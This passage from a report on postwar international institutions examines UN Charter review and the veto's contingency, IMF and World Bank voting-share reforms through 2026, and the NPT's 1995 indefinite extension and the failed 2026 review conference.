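Time's *This Is It* reported as the conference ended that the smaller states had put great hope in amending the Charter later, but the best they could get was a provision for a future constitutional convention. This became Article 109. The American delegation had wanted to require a three-fourths vote of the Assembly to call such a conference. By 8 June it would accept two thirds and did not strongly oppose a fixed date. It had little left to bargain with because the newspapers had already published its position.

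As adopted in 1945, Article 109 allowed two thirds of the Assembly and any seven of the eleven Council members to call a conference to review the Charter. No permanent member could veto the call. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the question would automatically go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could call one. But the conference's recommendations would still need the same ratifications as any other amendment.

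The great powers had thus made it easier to hold a review conference, but not to change the Charter. When Truman closed the San Francisco conference on 26 June, he told the delegates that the Charter would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". The question of a review came up on schedule in 1955, but no conference followed.

### What could have gone otherwise

Van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that some great-power veto was close to inevitable, that France's permanent seat was highly contingent, and that the broad reading of the veto was somewhat contingent. They spent twenty hours on the work, and no expert in the field reviewed it. It contains several mistakes, though none seriously weakens these conclusions. They write that either the Assembly or seven Council members can trigger a review conference, but Article 109 requires both. They say a conference was "scheduled" for 1955,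 when the Charter scheduled only a vote on whether to hold one. They attribute the Senate's rejection of the League to the lack of a veto, but the United States would have had one on the League's Council, and senators objected chiefly to the duty to defend other members' territory. They also say the United States used the veto within a couple of years of the UN's founding, but it cast its first in 1970.

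The first conclusion is the safest, since the Soviet government and the American Senate each insisted on a veto for their own reasons. James puts the minimum number of vetoes at three, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Connally came close to saying so at the time, when he remarked that the Americans could make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it".

France's seat depended on someone offering it and France accepting. The offer seems to have been fairly secure. Van der Merwe and Hadshar credit it largely to Churchill, who they say wanted another European power to balance American influence. James says Britain wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and a fellow colonial empire at the table. The idea predated Churchill's lobbying, since the Foreign Office's earliest plans already put France on the great-power council, according to Engelsberg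 Ideas' *Dumbarton Oaks*.

France's acceptance of a permanent seat was more doubtful. Before San Francisco, its government indicated that it would not take the seat, and it considered leading the smaller states instead. Stettinius courted France, and according to Schlesinger, its change of mind caused the campaign against the veto to gradually collapse. One French diplomat advised Paris that a veto could keep the Council from "meddling unduly" in France's own affairs, by which he probably meant the colonies. *What does it take to be a great power?* (Heimann 2014) treats the case as an example of how the end of a very large war lets a weak state win privileges through its symbolic and moral assets. France had an empire to protect and might well have accepted the seat anyway, so "highly contingent" may be a little strong.

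China's seat depended on the United States. Roosevelt wanted China as a counterweight in Asia, and China appears in the Moscow declaration and in Hull's plan of December 1943. US State Department papers from the 1943 summit conferences show the Chinese government endorsing an American scheme that put it among the four leading powers. But the Chinese delegation arrived at Dumbarton Oaks after the main negotiation was over, and William Fox, a political scientist writing in 1946, ranked China and France as "second-class members of the first-class group". If Roosevelt had taken a different view of China in 1942 or 1943, it is hard to see who else would have pressed its claim. By 1945 the choice of China was much harder to undo than the choice of France. The United States also sponsored Brazil, which failed to get a seat because Britain and the Soviet Union objected and the Americans did not think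 it worth a fight. Article 108 has protected the results of these bargains as firmly as it has protected the three vetoes without which there would have been no Charter.

The veto could have ended up narrower or broader. It might not have applied to peaceful settlement if Evatt had won a few more votes or Connally had been less determined. If Stalin had been more stubborn in June, and the conference had survived the quarrel, it might have covered discussion as well. Even the signed text was ambiguous, since "concurring votes" could mean that all five permanent members had to vote yes. One analyst in 1946 assumed that an absence or an abstention would defeat a resolution. The Council came to treat only a permanent member's vote against a resolution as a veto. Under the stricter reading, the Soviet Union's absence in June 1950 would have blocked the resolutions on Korea.

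## The Bretton Woods institutions, 1944–2026: votes that were meant to be adjusted

The founders of the IMF expected its voting shares to change. The UN Charter names five permanent members and sets no date for reconsidering them, whereas the Fund's Articles of Agreement have required a review of quotas every five years from the start. These reviews have moved votes between countries, most noticeably towards China. But the two latest quota increases, agreed in 2010 and 2023, both had to wait years for the US Congress.

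### Keynes, White and the first quotas

The 44 governments that met at Bretton Woods in July 1944 worked from a text that the British and American treasuries had largely settled beforehand. John Maynard Keynes, for Britain, had proposed a Clearing Union, a sort of bank for central banks. A country that imported more than it exported could have run an overdraft there, up to a limit based on its prewar trade. Countries with large surpluses would have paid charges on them, giving creditors as well as debtors a reason to adjust. Britain expected to be a debtor after the war, and the United States would be the main creditor.

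Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury proposed a smaller fund. Each member would pay in gold and its own currency in advance and could then draw on the pool, so the United States could lose no more than its own subscription. Under Keynes's plan, overdrafts could have reached about $26 billion, with the United States bearing most of the risk. The conference agreed on a fund much closer to White's plan, totaling $8.8 billion, of which the United States would contribute $2.75 billion. Keynes did get a clause allowing members to restrict dealings in a currency the Fund had declared scarce, but the Fund has never used it.

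The formula for the quotas was designed to produce results chosen in advance. In 1943 White asked Raymond Mikesell, a young economist on his staff, to devise it. Mikesell later recalled that White had told him roughly what it should produce: about $2.9 billion for the United States, half as much for Britain and its colonies, slightly less for the Soviet Union, and less again for China. These were Roosevelt's "Four Policemen" in order of rank. Mikesell tried different weights for national income, gold and dollar reserves, imports and the variability of exports until the results roughly matched White's targets. The delegates then bargained over the figures, and the Soviet Union got a quota of $1.2 billion, though it never joined the IMF.

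### The end of fixed exchange rates

The monetary system created at Bretton Woods lasted less than thirty years. Members fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. A member could change its rate by more than 10 per cent only with the International Monetary Fund's agreement. By the 1960s foreigners held more dollars than the American gold stock could cover. President Richard Nixon stopped the gold sales on 15 August 1971, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating.

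The Articles required fixed rates until members amended them in 1978 to allow floating, so for about five years the Fund's largest members ignored its central rule, but none of them left. The Fund still had money, staff and members that needed loans. It lent to countries hit by the oil price rises of the 1970s, then to Latin American governments in the debt crisis of the 1980s, and later to former communist countries. The World Bank had changed its work even earlier. Its first loan, in 1947, was $250 million to France for reconstruction, but the Marshall Plan soon provided far more than the Bank could lend in Europe, so the Bank turned to poorer countries. Both organisations kept their weighted votes throughout, so states that had gained influence under fixed exchange rates kept it when the Fund moved to crisis lending.

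### From quotas to votes

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account, valued from a basket of major currencies. Ethiopia's quota is SDR 300.7 million (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*), which adds 3,007 votes to its 1,452 basic votes for a total of 4,459. The United States has the same 1,452 basic votes and 829,942 from its quota.

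Basic votes were a concession to the equality of states. They made up about 11 per cent of the total under the quotas agreed in 1944, but their number stayed the same while quotas grew, and by the 2000s their share had fallen to about 2 per cent. An amendment agreed in 2008 fixed their share at 5.502 per cent of all votes.

The table's voting shares come from figures the IMF (2010) published when it agreed its last big reform and from its annual report for 2025. The output shares are rounded and calculated at market exchange rates, and other estimates differ slightly.

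| | Votes before 2006 (%) | Votes after the 2008 reform (%) | Votes, 30 April 2025 (%) | World output, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.02 | 16.73 | 16.49 | about 26 |
| Japan | 6.11 | 6.23 | 6.14 | about 4 |
| China | 2.93 | 3.81 | 6.08 | about 17 |
| India | 1.92 | 2.34 | 2.63 | about 4 |

By this measure the United States has too few votes, while Japan and many of the smaller rich economies have more than their share of world output would give them. Belgium and the Netherlands together have 154,376 votes and India has 132,596, although India's economy is more than twice the size of theirs combined. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises India's share of world output to about 8 per cent, which strengthens its case for more votes.

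The choice of measure matters because the Fund has a formula for what each quota ought to be. The current version, from 2008, takes a country's share of the world total on each of four measures and combines them:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The formula's GDP measure is a blend of output at market rates (60 per cent) and output adjusted for price differences between countries (40 per cent). Openness measures a country's trade and other current payments, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the largest shares, and the Fund then rescales the results to total 100 per cent. In the 2010 figures, the United States had 21.6 per cent of blended GDP but only 17.0 per cent of quotas under the formula. The Netherlands, which trades heavily for its size, had 1.3 per cent of blended GDP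 and 1.9 per cent of quotas.

The quota formula is not binding. In 2010 it put China's share of quotas at 7.9 per cent, but members agreed on 6.4 per cent. The United States ended up with slightly more than its formula share. The IMF (2026) acknowledges that members now disagree about whether the formula still meets the principles behind it.

### The 85 per cent rule

The Fund can approve loans and many policies by a simple majority, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so the United States cannot block them with its votes alone. More important decisions need 70 or 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has a veto over those that need 85 per cent, which include changes to quotas and amendments to the Articles.

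Groups of other members could also reach the blocking share of just over 15 per cent. Germany, France, Britain and Italy together had 16.4 per cent of the votes in April 2025. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original members of the BRICS group, had 14.1 per cent, just short of a veto. With Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined the group in 2024 and 2025, they had 16.8 per cent, slightly more than the United States. But these countries disagree about a great deal, and they could block a decision only if enough of them voted together.

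The threshold for amendments has risen since 1944, when it was 80 per cent of the votes and the United States was due to have about 28 per cent. As the US share fell towards 20 per cent, the country risked losing its veto. The 1978 amendment that legalised floating currencies also raised the threshold for future amendments to 85 per cent. Members had already adopted that threshold for general quota changes in 1969, when the six countries of the European Economic Community wanted a veto of their own. The World Bank raised its own amendment threshold to 85 per cent in 1989. The United States has thus lost about two fifths of its original voting share at the Fund without losing its veto.

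America's share of the votes is not far above 15 per cent. It would fall just below that level if every other member's votes rose by 12 per cent and America's stayed the same. But the other members cannot make this change without America's consent, because a general change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes.

### The 2010 reform

In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas, shift shares towards large emerging economies and have members elect the whole Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day. Until then the five largest members had each appointed a director. Electing every director required amending the Articles, and the governors made the quota increases conditional on that amendment. The Congressional Research Service (2015) noted that the package therefore could not take effect without the United States, which had still not accepted it more than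 four years later.

President Barack Obama's administration had helped negotiate the reform, but American law does not let the executive accept a larger quota without Congress. The U.S. Code authorises the American governor of the Fund to consent to the 2010 package's increase of SDR 40.87 billion only to the extent that Congress has provided for it in spending laws. Congress did so in December 2015, and the reform took effect on 26 January 2016.

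China gained the most, with its voting share rising from 3.81 to 6.07 per cent, while India gained about 0.3 of a percentage point. Britain's share fell from 4.29 to 4.02 per cent and Saudi Arabia's from 2.80 to 2.01, and the United States lost a quarter of a percentage point. Counting the smaller adjustments that began in 2006, China's share more than doubled in ten years, a substantial change by the standards of the postwar settlement. But China was already the world's second-largest economy in 2010, and it still had fewer votes than Japan after the reform.

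### The 2023 increase

The next review ended in 2020 with no increase. The sixteenth review followed and concluded on 15 December 2023, when the governors approved a 50 per cent increase for every member, worth SDR 238.6 billion according to the IMF (2023). Because the increase is the same percentage for every member, it leaves each member's share of the votes unchanged. In April 2025, for example, the United States had 831,394 of 5,041,052 votes, or 16.49 per cent. Multiplying both numbers by 1.5 gives 1,247,091 of 7,561,578, which is the same share.

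This works exactly only because basic votes grow with the total. Under the pre-2008 rule, Ethiopia would have kept 1,452 basic votes while every member's quota votes grew by half, and its share would have fallen from 0.088 to 0.080 per cent. Smaller members lost voting share in this way through repeated quota increases over several decades after 1944.

The increase takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of quotas have consented. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) records that 132 members with 72.78 per cent had done so by 29 October 2025. They included China, Japan, India and Russia, but not the United States, Italy or Mexico. The United States holds about 17.4 per cent of quotas, so even if every other member consented, the total would reach only about 82.6 per cent.

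Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Congress had left the increase out of a spending bill that March, despite support from the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and his predecessor, Janet Yellen. Some Republicans thought the increase favoured China, because the 2023 deal also promised to look at redistributing quotas later. President Donald Trump's next budget request included it again. In May the Executive Board gave members another six months, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF. The Board can postpone the deadline by a simple majority of votes cast.

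The increase was still pending in mid-October, when Bessent said he was working to secure approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). It had probably not taken effect by early December. In late November the IMF's page on voting power still mentioned only the increases agreed in 2010, and *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* (Puri, 2026) reports that Congress had not yet agreed on government funding as of 1 December.

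The delay has done little damage to IMF lending because the Fund can borrow from its members. Most lenders have extended their agreements until the increase takes effect or until the end of 2027, whichever comes first. China had provided about 11 per cent of this money by October 2025, but loans to the Fund carry no votes. The borrowing also makes it easier for Congress to put off approving the increase.

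### Realignment in late 2026

Realignment, the Fund's term for changing members' relative shares, has moved more slowly still. In October 2024 the Bretton Woods Project (2024) reported that the Fund was to develop possible approaches by June 2025. In April 2025 the ministers who advise the Fund asked instead for general principles, to be ready a year later.

Those principles appeared in April 2026. Under them, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, the poorest members should keep their shares, and each review should avoid "excessive change" in any one member's share, whether up or down. Members have agreed to work on a new formula, but the principles include neither a formula nor target shares. The next review is due by December 2028.

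The Standard's *IMF urged to accelerate quota realignment* reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, has called for realignment as early as possible. The American position is more conditional. Bessent accepted in October 2026 that any realignment should reflect the world economy and a new formula, but he also said that the Fund had enough money and that future reviews should depend on how much it needed. This could be a serious obstacle, because no member's quota can change without its consent, so past realignments have usually given some members a bigger increase than others. If the Fund does not need an increase, there is no obvious way to shift votes unless a member agrees to a smaller quota.

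### The World Bank and the choice of leaders

The World Bank has followed a similar course. According to figures compiled by the G20 Research Group, apparently from shortly before 2010, China, India, Russia, Italy and Canada each had about 45,000 votes at the Bank's main lending arm, or 2.78 per cent, against 16.38 per cent for the United States. A reform in 2010 and a capital increase in 2018 raised China's shareholding to about 6 per cent, while the 2018 increase reduced the United States' share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The Bank reviews its shareholding every five years, and another review fell due in 2025. In April 2026 the United States still had enough votes to block an amendment.

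All twelve managing directors of the IMF have been European and all fourteen presidents of the World Bank have been American citizens, though neither institution's Articles reserve the top job for any nationality. The custom dates from 1946, when the American government wanted one of its own citizens to lead the Bank, which would have to sell bonds to Wall Street. It thought it improper to claim both posts, so a Belgian, Camille Gutt, was chosen to lead the Fund.

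A simple majority can choose either leader, so the 85 per cent rule does not protect this custom. The United States, Japan, Britain and the members of the European Union can protect it if they vote together, because they had just over 52 per cent of IMF votes between them in April 2025. In practice, many directors cast the votes of mixed groups of countries, so the voting blocs are less clear-cut. Rival candidates have included Agustín Carstens of Mexico for the Fund in 2011 and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria for the Bank in 2012, who both lost. The 2026 principles call for an "open, inclusive, merit-based" choice of managing director and do not mention Europe.

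### How the Fund differs from the Security Council

The Fund is more flexible than the Security Council partly because votes are easier to divide than permanent seats. Members can trade a tenth of a percentage point of votes, and a country that wants more votes has to contribute more money, which gives the others something in return. The formula also helps because, although it is a political compromise, it lets China point to an official figure showing that it is under-represented. India has no such figure to support its request for a permanent seat.

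A review date obliges members only to hold a review. The reviews that ended in 2020 and 2023 left relative shares unchanged. If every future review gave China as large a gain as the 2010 reform did and took effect on time, its share of votes would take about 25 years to reach its 2024 share of world output. The United States can slow even that without openly opposing it. Its administrations supported the 2010 and 2023 changes, but Congress delayed them by not acting.

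## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968–2026: a cut-off date that became permanent

The NPT is the only part of the postwar settlement that began with a time limit. Its drafters gave it 25 years, after which the parties had to decide how much longer it should run. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and set no date for reconsidering. That also indefinitely extended the treaty's distinction between the five nuclear-weapon states and all other states.

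### The bargain, article by article

In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to spread nuclear weapons, and in Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire them. Article I bars the five from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make a bomb but leaves them free to help one another, as the United States has long helped Britain. It also forbids them to transfer control of their weapons. The United States argues that the nuclear bombs it keeps in several European countries comply with this rule because American forces retain control of them in peacetime.

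Article III puts all the peaceful nuclear activities of non-nuclear-weapon states under IAEA inspection, known as safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, although each voluntarily lets the agency inspect some civilian sites. The article also bars parties from supplying nuclear material or equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material involved. For years many exporters took this to require safeguards only on what they sold. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy an inspected reactor and produce material for bombs in an uninspected one.

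Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so long as its use conforms with Articles I and II. This condition is hard to apply because the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons, so a state can come very close to a bomb while claiming to exercise its right. Article V promises non-nuclear states cheap access to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for projects such as digging canals. Article V remains in the treaty, although two of the treaty's review committees had agreed by 1995 that no benefits had materialised, according to *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995).

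Article VI commits states to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race "at an early date" and towards disarmament, but it does not provide for anyone to judge whether they are doing so. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but its advisory opinions are not binding.

The parties have never amended the NPT. Under Article VIII it is even harder to amend than the UN Charter, because any of the five nuclear-weapon states, or any party on the IAEA's 35-member board, can block a change. A Charter amendment binds every UN member once it takes effect, but an NPT amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Even if India persuaded all five nuclear-weapon states to recognise it as one, a party that objected could keep to the old text.

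The cut-off date of 1 January 1967 appears in one sentence of Article IX, in a paragraph about how the treaty enters into force. Article X contains the right to withdraw and the 25-year term. A state that withdraws must explain the "extraordinary events" behind its decision to the other parties and the Security Council, but the treaty gives nobody the power to reject the explanation.

### Why the five match the permanent five

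The NPT's drafters defined the nuclear-weapon states by whether they had already tested a bomb, rather than by permanent membership of the Security Council. The latest country to test was communist China, in October 1964. The government in Taiwan, which held China's UN seat until 1971, ratified the NPT in 1970 as a state without nuclear weapons, so for about a year and a half one permanent member was in the lower of the treaty's two tiers. France and communist China did not join the treaty until 1992.

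A different cut-off date would have produced a different list of nuclear-weapon states. The same rule written at the end of 1959 would have recognised only three, because France first tested in February 1960, and a treaty written ten years later than this one would have included India. The match with the Security Council's five permanent members was still only partly luck. Countries that the victors treated as great powers in 1945 were more likely than most to have the money and ambition to build a bomb, and the other obvious candidates, Germany and Japan, had just lost the war.

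The treaty defines five nuclear-weapon states and obliges them to negotiate about disarmament. It neither forbids nor permits their weapons, though Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) follows a common shorthand in describing the five as the only countries the treaty permits to possess nuclear weapons. A large part of the argument in 1995 was about whether making the treaty permanent would turn the lack of a ban into a permanent right.

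### Where the 25 years came from

Neither the American draft of 1965 nor the Soviet draft of 1967 had a time limit. The limit came from American allies and European neutrals, as Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* (2021). West German officials worried that the treaty would hold back their industry. Switzerland argued that non-nuclear states could not take the responsibility of "tying their hands indefinitely" if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arms. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst.

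Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with each state free to leave at the end of a term on six months' notice. The Soviet Union objected to such an easy exit, and the final draft set a single term of 25 years followed by a conference. Germany had wanted five to ten years. Twenty-five years was long for a security treaty. Onderco notes that about half of such treaties have a fixed duration, and that their average term is five years. One historian of the negotiations suggests the drafters chose 25 years because the nuclear age was then about that old.

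The clause required the conference to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods". It did not include an option to let the treaty lapse.

### The 1995 conference

By 1995 the allies who had insisted on the limit no longer wanted it. The United States had reassured them with conventional military help and promises of nuclear protection, and the Cold War was over. Opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that had stayed out of the Cold War blocs, and their complaint was about disarmament. Malaysia told the conference that the two largest nuclear powers had 40,000 warheads, compared with 38,700 in 1970. The comparison was a little unfair, because the total had risen far above both figures in the 1980s and was shrinking quickly by 1995.

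The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May. Because the decision needed a majority of all 178 parties, an absent state in effect counted as a vote against any proposal. Only 84 parties had attended the previous review. The United States had pushed for New York over Geneva, where the earlier reviews took place, partly because more small countries had missions in New York. The US Department of Energy paid for a delegate from Palau to attend. In total, 175 states took part.

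The parties considered three proposals. Canada's only extended the treaty indefinitely, and it eventually had 111 sponsors, well over the 90 it needed. Mexico's added recommendations for action on disarmament to an indefinite extension. Indonesia and 13 other states proposed successive 25-year periods, each starting automatically unless a majority decided otherwise.

Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, the conference president, wanted to avoid a vote that would have exposed the split. He gathered about 25 leading delegations to work on a South African proposal for new disarmament principles and stricter reviews, and he brought in the extension only after they had agreed on these. On 11 May he announced that a majority plainly existed, heard no objection and brought down the gavel. The decision, printed in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1995), states that "as a majority exists" for indefinite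 extension, the treaty shall continue indefinitely. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes this as a consensus that there was a majority.

Several states objected straight afterwards. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia denied there was a consensus, said a secret ballot would have gone differently and called the extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states. Nigeria said it could not support the decision. Syria would not agree while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Iran described the result as a "conditional indefinite extension", but the decision contained no condition. China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, said nobody should interpret the extension as perpetuating their prerogative to possess nuclear weapons.

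Accounts differ on how far pressure explains the outcome. The publisher's summary of Onderco's book states that most parties opposed indefinite extension when the question came up. Rauf and Johnson count some 80 states in favour during the conference's opening debate, with ten against, seven for alternatives and the rest uncommitted. Both could be right, since the lobbying had started long before the conference. President Bill Clinton sent messages to Mexico and Egypt, and Mexico had just received an American economic rescue package. Rauf and Johnson, one of whom had been on the Canadian delegation, concede that the pressure was sometimes heavy but think most states had decided for their own reasons that a lasting treaty made them safer. The opponents also weakened their position by not uniting early behind one alternative. Nigeria wanted one short extension, Venezuela had its own scheme,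 and the supporters of rolling periods settled on 25 years only in late April, after the conference had begun.

### The promises and the lost leverage

The non-nuclear states got two further decisions and a resolution in return. The parties would hold review conferences every five years, with preparatory meetings in the three years before each. They would complete a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests and immediately start talks to ban the production of material for bombs. The five nuclear states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut their arsenals. Exporters would sell nuclear goods only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. The resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which the Arab states wanted because of Israel's arsenal.

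The record on these promises is poor. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The talks on bomb material have never begun, and there is no Middle East zone. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals by more than two thirds, though the end of the Cold War had at least as much to do with this as anything agreed in New York. Their last treaty limiting those arsenals expired in February 2026.

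Bunn (1994), a lawyer who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, expected the 1995 decision to give the non-nuclear parties "real bargaining leverage" over the five nuclear-weapon states for the first time since they joined. If they chose permanence, they could use that leverage only once. Using it was also awkward, because the weaker states needed the treaty to protect them from their neighbours. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, wrote that these states "simultaneously wanted and feared" the threat to topple the treaty.

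Indonesia's plan would have kept some of that leverage at little risk. The treaty would have continued by default, so a deadlock could not have ended it, but a majority could have reopened the question in 2020. This probably would not have forced the five nuclear powers to disarm. Review conferences had ended without agreement in 1980 and 1990, and the nuclear powers did not seem especially worried, even with the 1995 decision still ahead. But a dated decision would have given them a reason to make some progress over the previous 25 years. Since 1995, a failed review has had no effect on the treaty's legal force.

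### Has the treaty prevented proliferation?

In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. As of December 2026, nine countries have them.

| | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 |
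| United Kingdom | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |

Five countries got the bomb in the 19 years to 1964, and only four more have in the 62 years since. *Three Strikes* (2026), from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Only one country has ever joined the treaty and gone on to build a bomb.

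That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because states chose whether to join. Onderco cites research finding that the more severe the threat a country faced, the less likely it was to sign. India, Israel and Pakistan all had dangerous neighbours and stayed out. Several other states joined after giving up their weapons programmes. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it acceded in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil had set up inspections of each other's nuclear sites before either joined.

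Alliances probably explain much of why fewer countries built a bomb than early forecasts predicted. West Germany, Italy and Japan could all have built one, and all had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards one in the 1970s, until American pressure, backed by the threat of losing American support, stopped them. Cost also deterred Sweden, which studied a bomb for about two decades and dropped the idea partly because the money would have come from its conventional forces. The forecasts also tended to count countries that would be able to build a bomb, whether or not they would want one.

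For the treaty's first two decades, safeguards were weaker than they appeared. Iraq, a party to the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Even so, inspections make cheating slower and riskier, and a country can more easily do without a bomb if its neighbours have promised to do the same and let in inspectors. Alliances cannot explain why the many countries without a nuclear-armed protector did not build bombs, though few of them had much capacity to do so. The treaty has most likely reduced the number of nuclear states, but by much less than the gap between the 25 Kennedy warned of and today's nine.

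### India, North Korea and the ban treaty

India can join the NPT only by giving up its weapons, because its first test came seven years after the treaty's cut-off date. It has still obtained much of what the treaty offers without joining. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. In 1992 the group decided to supply only countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities, the condition the NPT parties endorsed in 1995. In 2005 the United States proposed nuclear trade with India despite this rule, and in September 2008 the group exempted India from it.

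India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its military ones closed. Supporters of the exemption argued that it brought more reactors under inspection and that India had not spread the technology to others. Critics replied that it rewarded India for staying out of the NPT, when other states had accepted full inspection to get the same trade. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The exemption did not change the NPT's text. Changing India's legal status under the treaty would have required an amendment, whereas the suppliers could change their own guidelines by consensus.

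North Korea invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause in March 1993, then suspended its notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract the withdrawal. Twenty years later, it has neither done so nor disarmed.

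Some non-nuclear states have tried to bypass the five recognised nuclear powers by writing their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession for everyone. It has been in force since January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, the ban has not removed any warheads, though it does record that a large share of the world's governments reject the NPT's two classes as a permanent arrangement.

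### The 2026 Review Conference

The stricter reviews promised in 1995 worked for a while. The parties agreed on 13 disarmament steps in 2000 and on a longer plan in 2010, but they have not agreed on a substantive outcome since. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, one of the unkept promises of 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which it had seized.

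The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, a few weeks after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran for the second time in less than a year. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early and cut it from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a paragraph stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it, while Iran refused to accept it and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Iran had already promised under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, but "never" arguably went further, since Article X lets any party leave the treaty. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to the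 conference, so neither side had to block it in public.

The text that nearly passed had little substance. It would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 and, over American objections, urged the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test ban. Those states would also have had to discuss their national reports with the other parties in the next review cycle, though Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that the last draft moved this discussion into a "private plenary". On disarmament, the text called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that this is weaker than Article VI, which already requires negotiations.

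The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled for four weeks about one another's arsenals and nuclear testing, yet Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons was among the passages dropped or weakened, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). China had stated much the same principle at the 1995 conference. On the last day the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately, but Russia, China and Iran opposed that too.

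Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern in which each conference fails over a single regional dispute, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such disputes. Chatham House also thinks review conferences are the wrong place to judge current crises, but adds that this one might well have failed over something else anyway. Elbahtimy's impression from the conference supports this: the last draft was so diluted that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether it passed.

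Observers disagree more about what the third consecutive failure means for the treaty itself. NTI denies that it is a collapse and compares the reviews to the annual UN climate conferences, which keep states talking even when they produce little. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the legal obligations remain in force but urged the parties to take the failures "very seriously". Elbahtimy calls it "self-soothing" to think the treaty can do without agreed outcomes, because a treaty's strength depends on governments continuing to accept it. By October, Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) was describing the review process as "becoming irrelevant". Six months after the conference, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

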